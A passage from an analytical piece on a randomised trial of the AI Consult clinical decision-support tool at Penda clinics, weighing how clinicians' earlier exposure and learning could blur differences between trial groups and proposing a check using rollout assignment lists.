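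Use of the older, push-button version is better documented. Obong’o and colleagues found that clinicians at all 16 clinics used it in 56,050 visits between February and October 2024. In their safety study of that version, Agweyu and colleagues report that Penda trained all its clinicians to use it, and that by September 2024 its use ranged from 41% of visits at one clinic to 81% at another. Both of the trial's groups would have had this experience, so it would not favour either one, but it means that few control clinicians were entirely new to AI advice.

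Clinicians seem to have learned from version 2. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. The first check happens before the clinician gets any advice on that part of the visit, so clinicians were apparently starting to avoid problems that the tool had flagged in earlier patients, or at least to write notes that it would not flag.

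Nobody measured whether these habits lasted once the tool was gone. If they lasted, the trial's two groups would have been more alike. Suppose AI Consult prevents 25% of treatment failures compared with clinicians who have never used it, and half of the control clinicians kept half of that benefit. The trial would then tend to show a reduction of about 20%. Carry-over of this size would make a real benefit harder to detect but could not by itself reduce a large effect to almost nothing.

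Some clinicians in the trial's AI group may also have been new to version 2. In the rollout, the tool barely reduced treatment errors in its first month, and the trial enrolled patients for only 12 weeks. Agweyu and colleagues do not describe an induction period, so these clinicians' early patients may not have had the tool's full benefit.

The rollout offers some reassurance about a different kind of leakage, in which clinicians pick up habits from colleagues. The alerts recorded in shadow mode did not become noticeably rarer among clinicians without the tool, even though they worked in the same clinics as colleagues receiving intensive coaching. One clinician did write, however, that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

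Penda has the assignment lists from both studies, so it could check for carry-over. Among the trial's control clinicians, it could compare the rated notes of those who had used version 2 in the rollout with the notes of those who had not. Because Penda assigned the tool at random in the rollout, this would be a reasonably fair test of what clinicians retain after they lose it. If the former users wrote better notes, that would suggest they had retained what they learned, and if they wrote worse notes, that would suggest they had come to depend on the tool. The same comparison for treatment failure would be too imprecise to show much, since the whole control group had only 94 failures.
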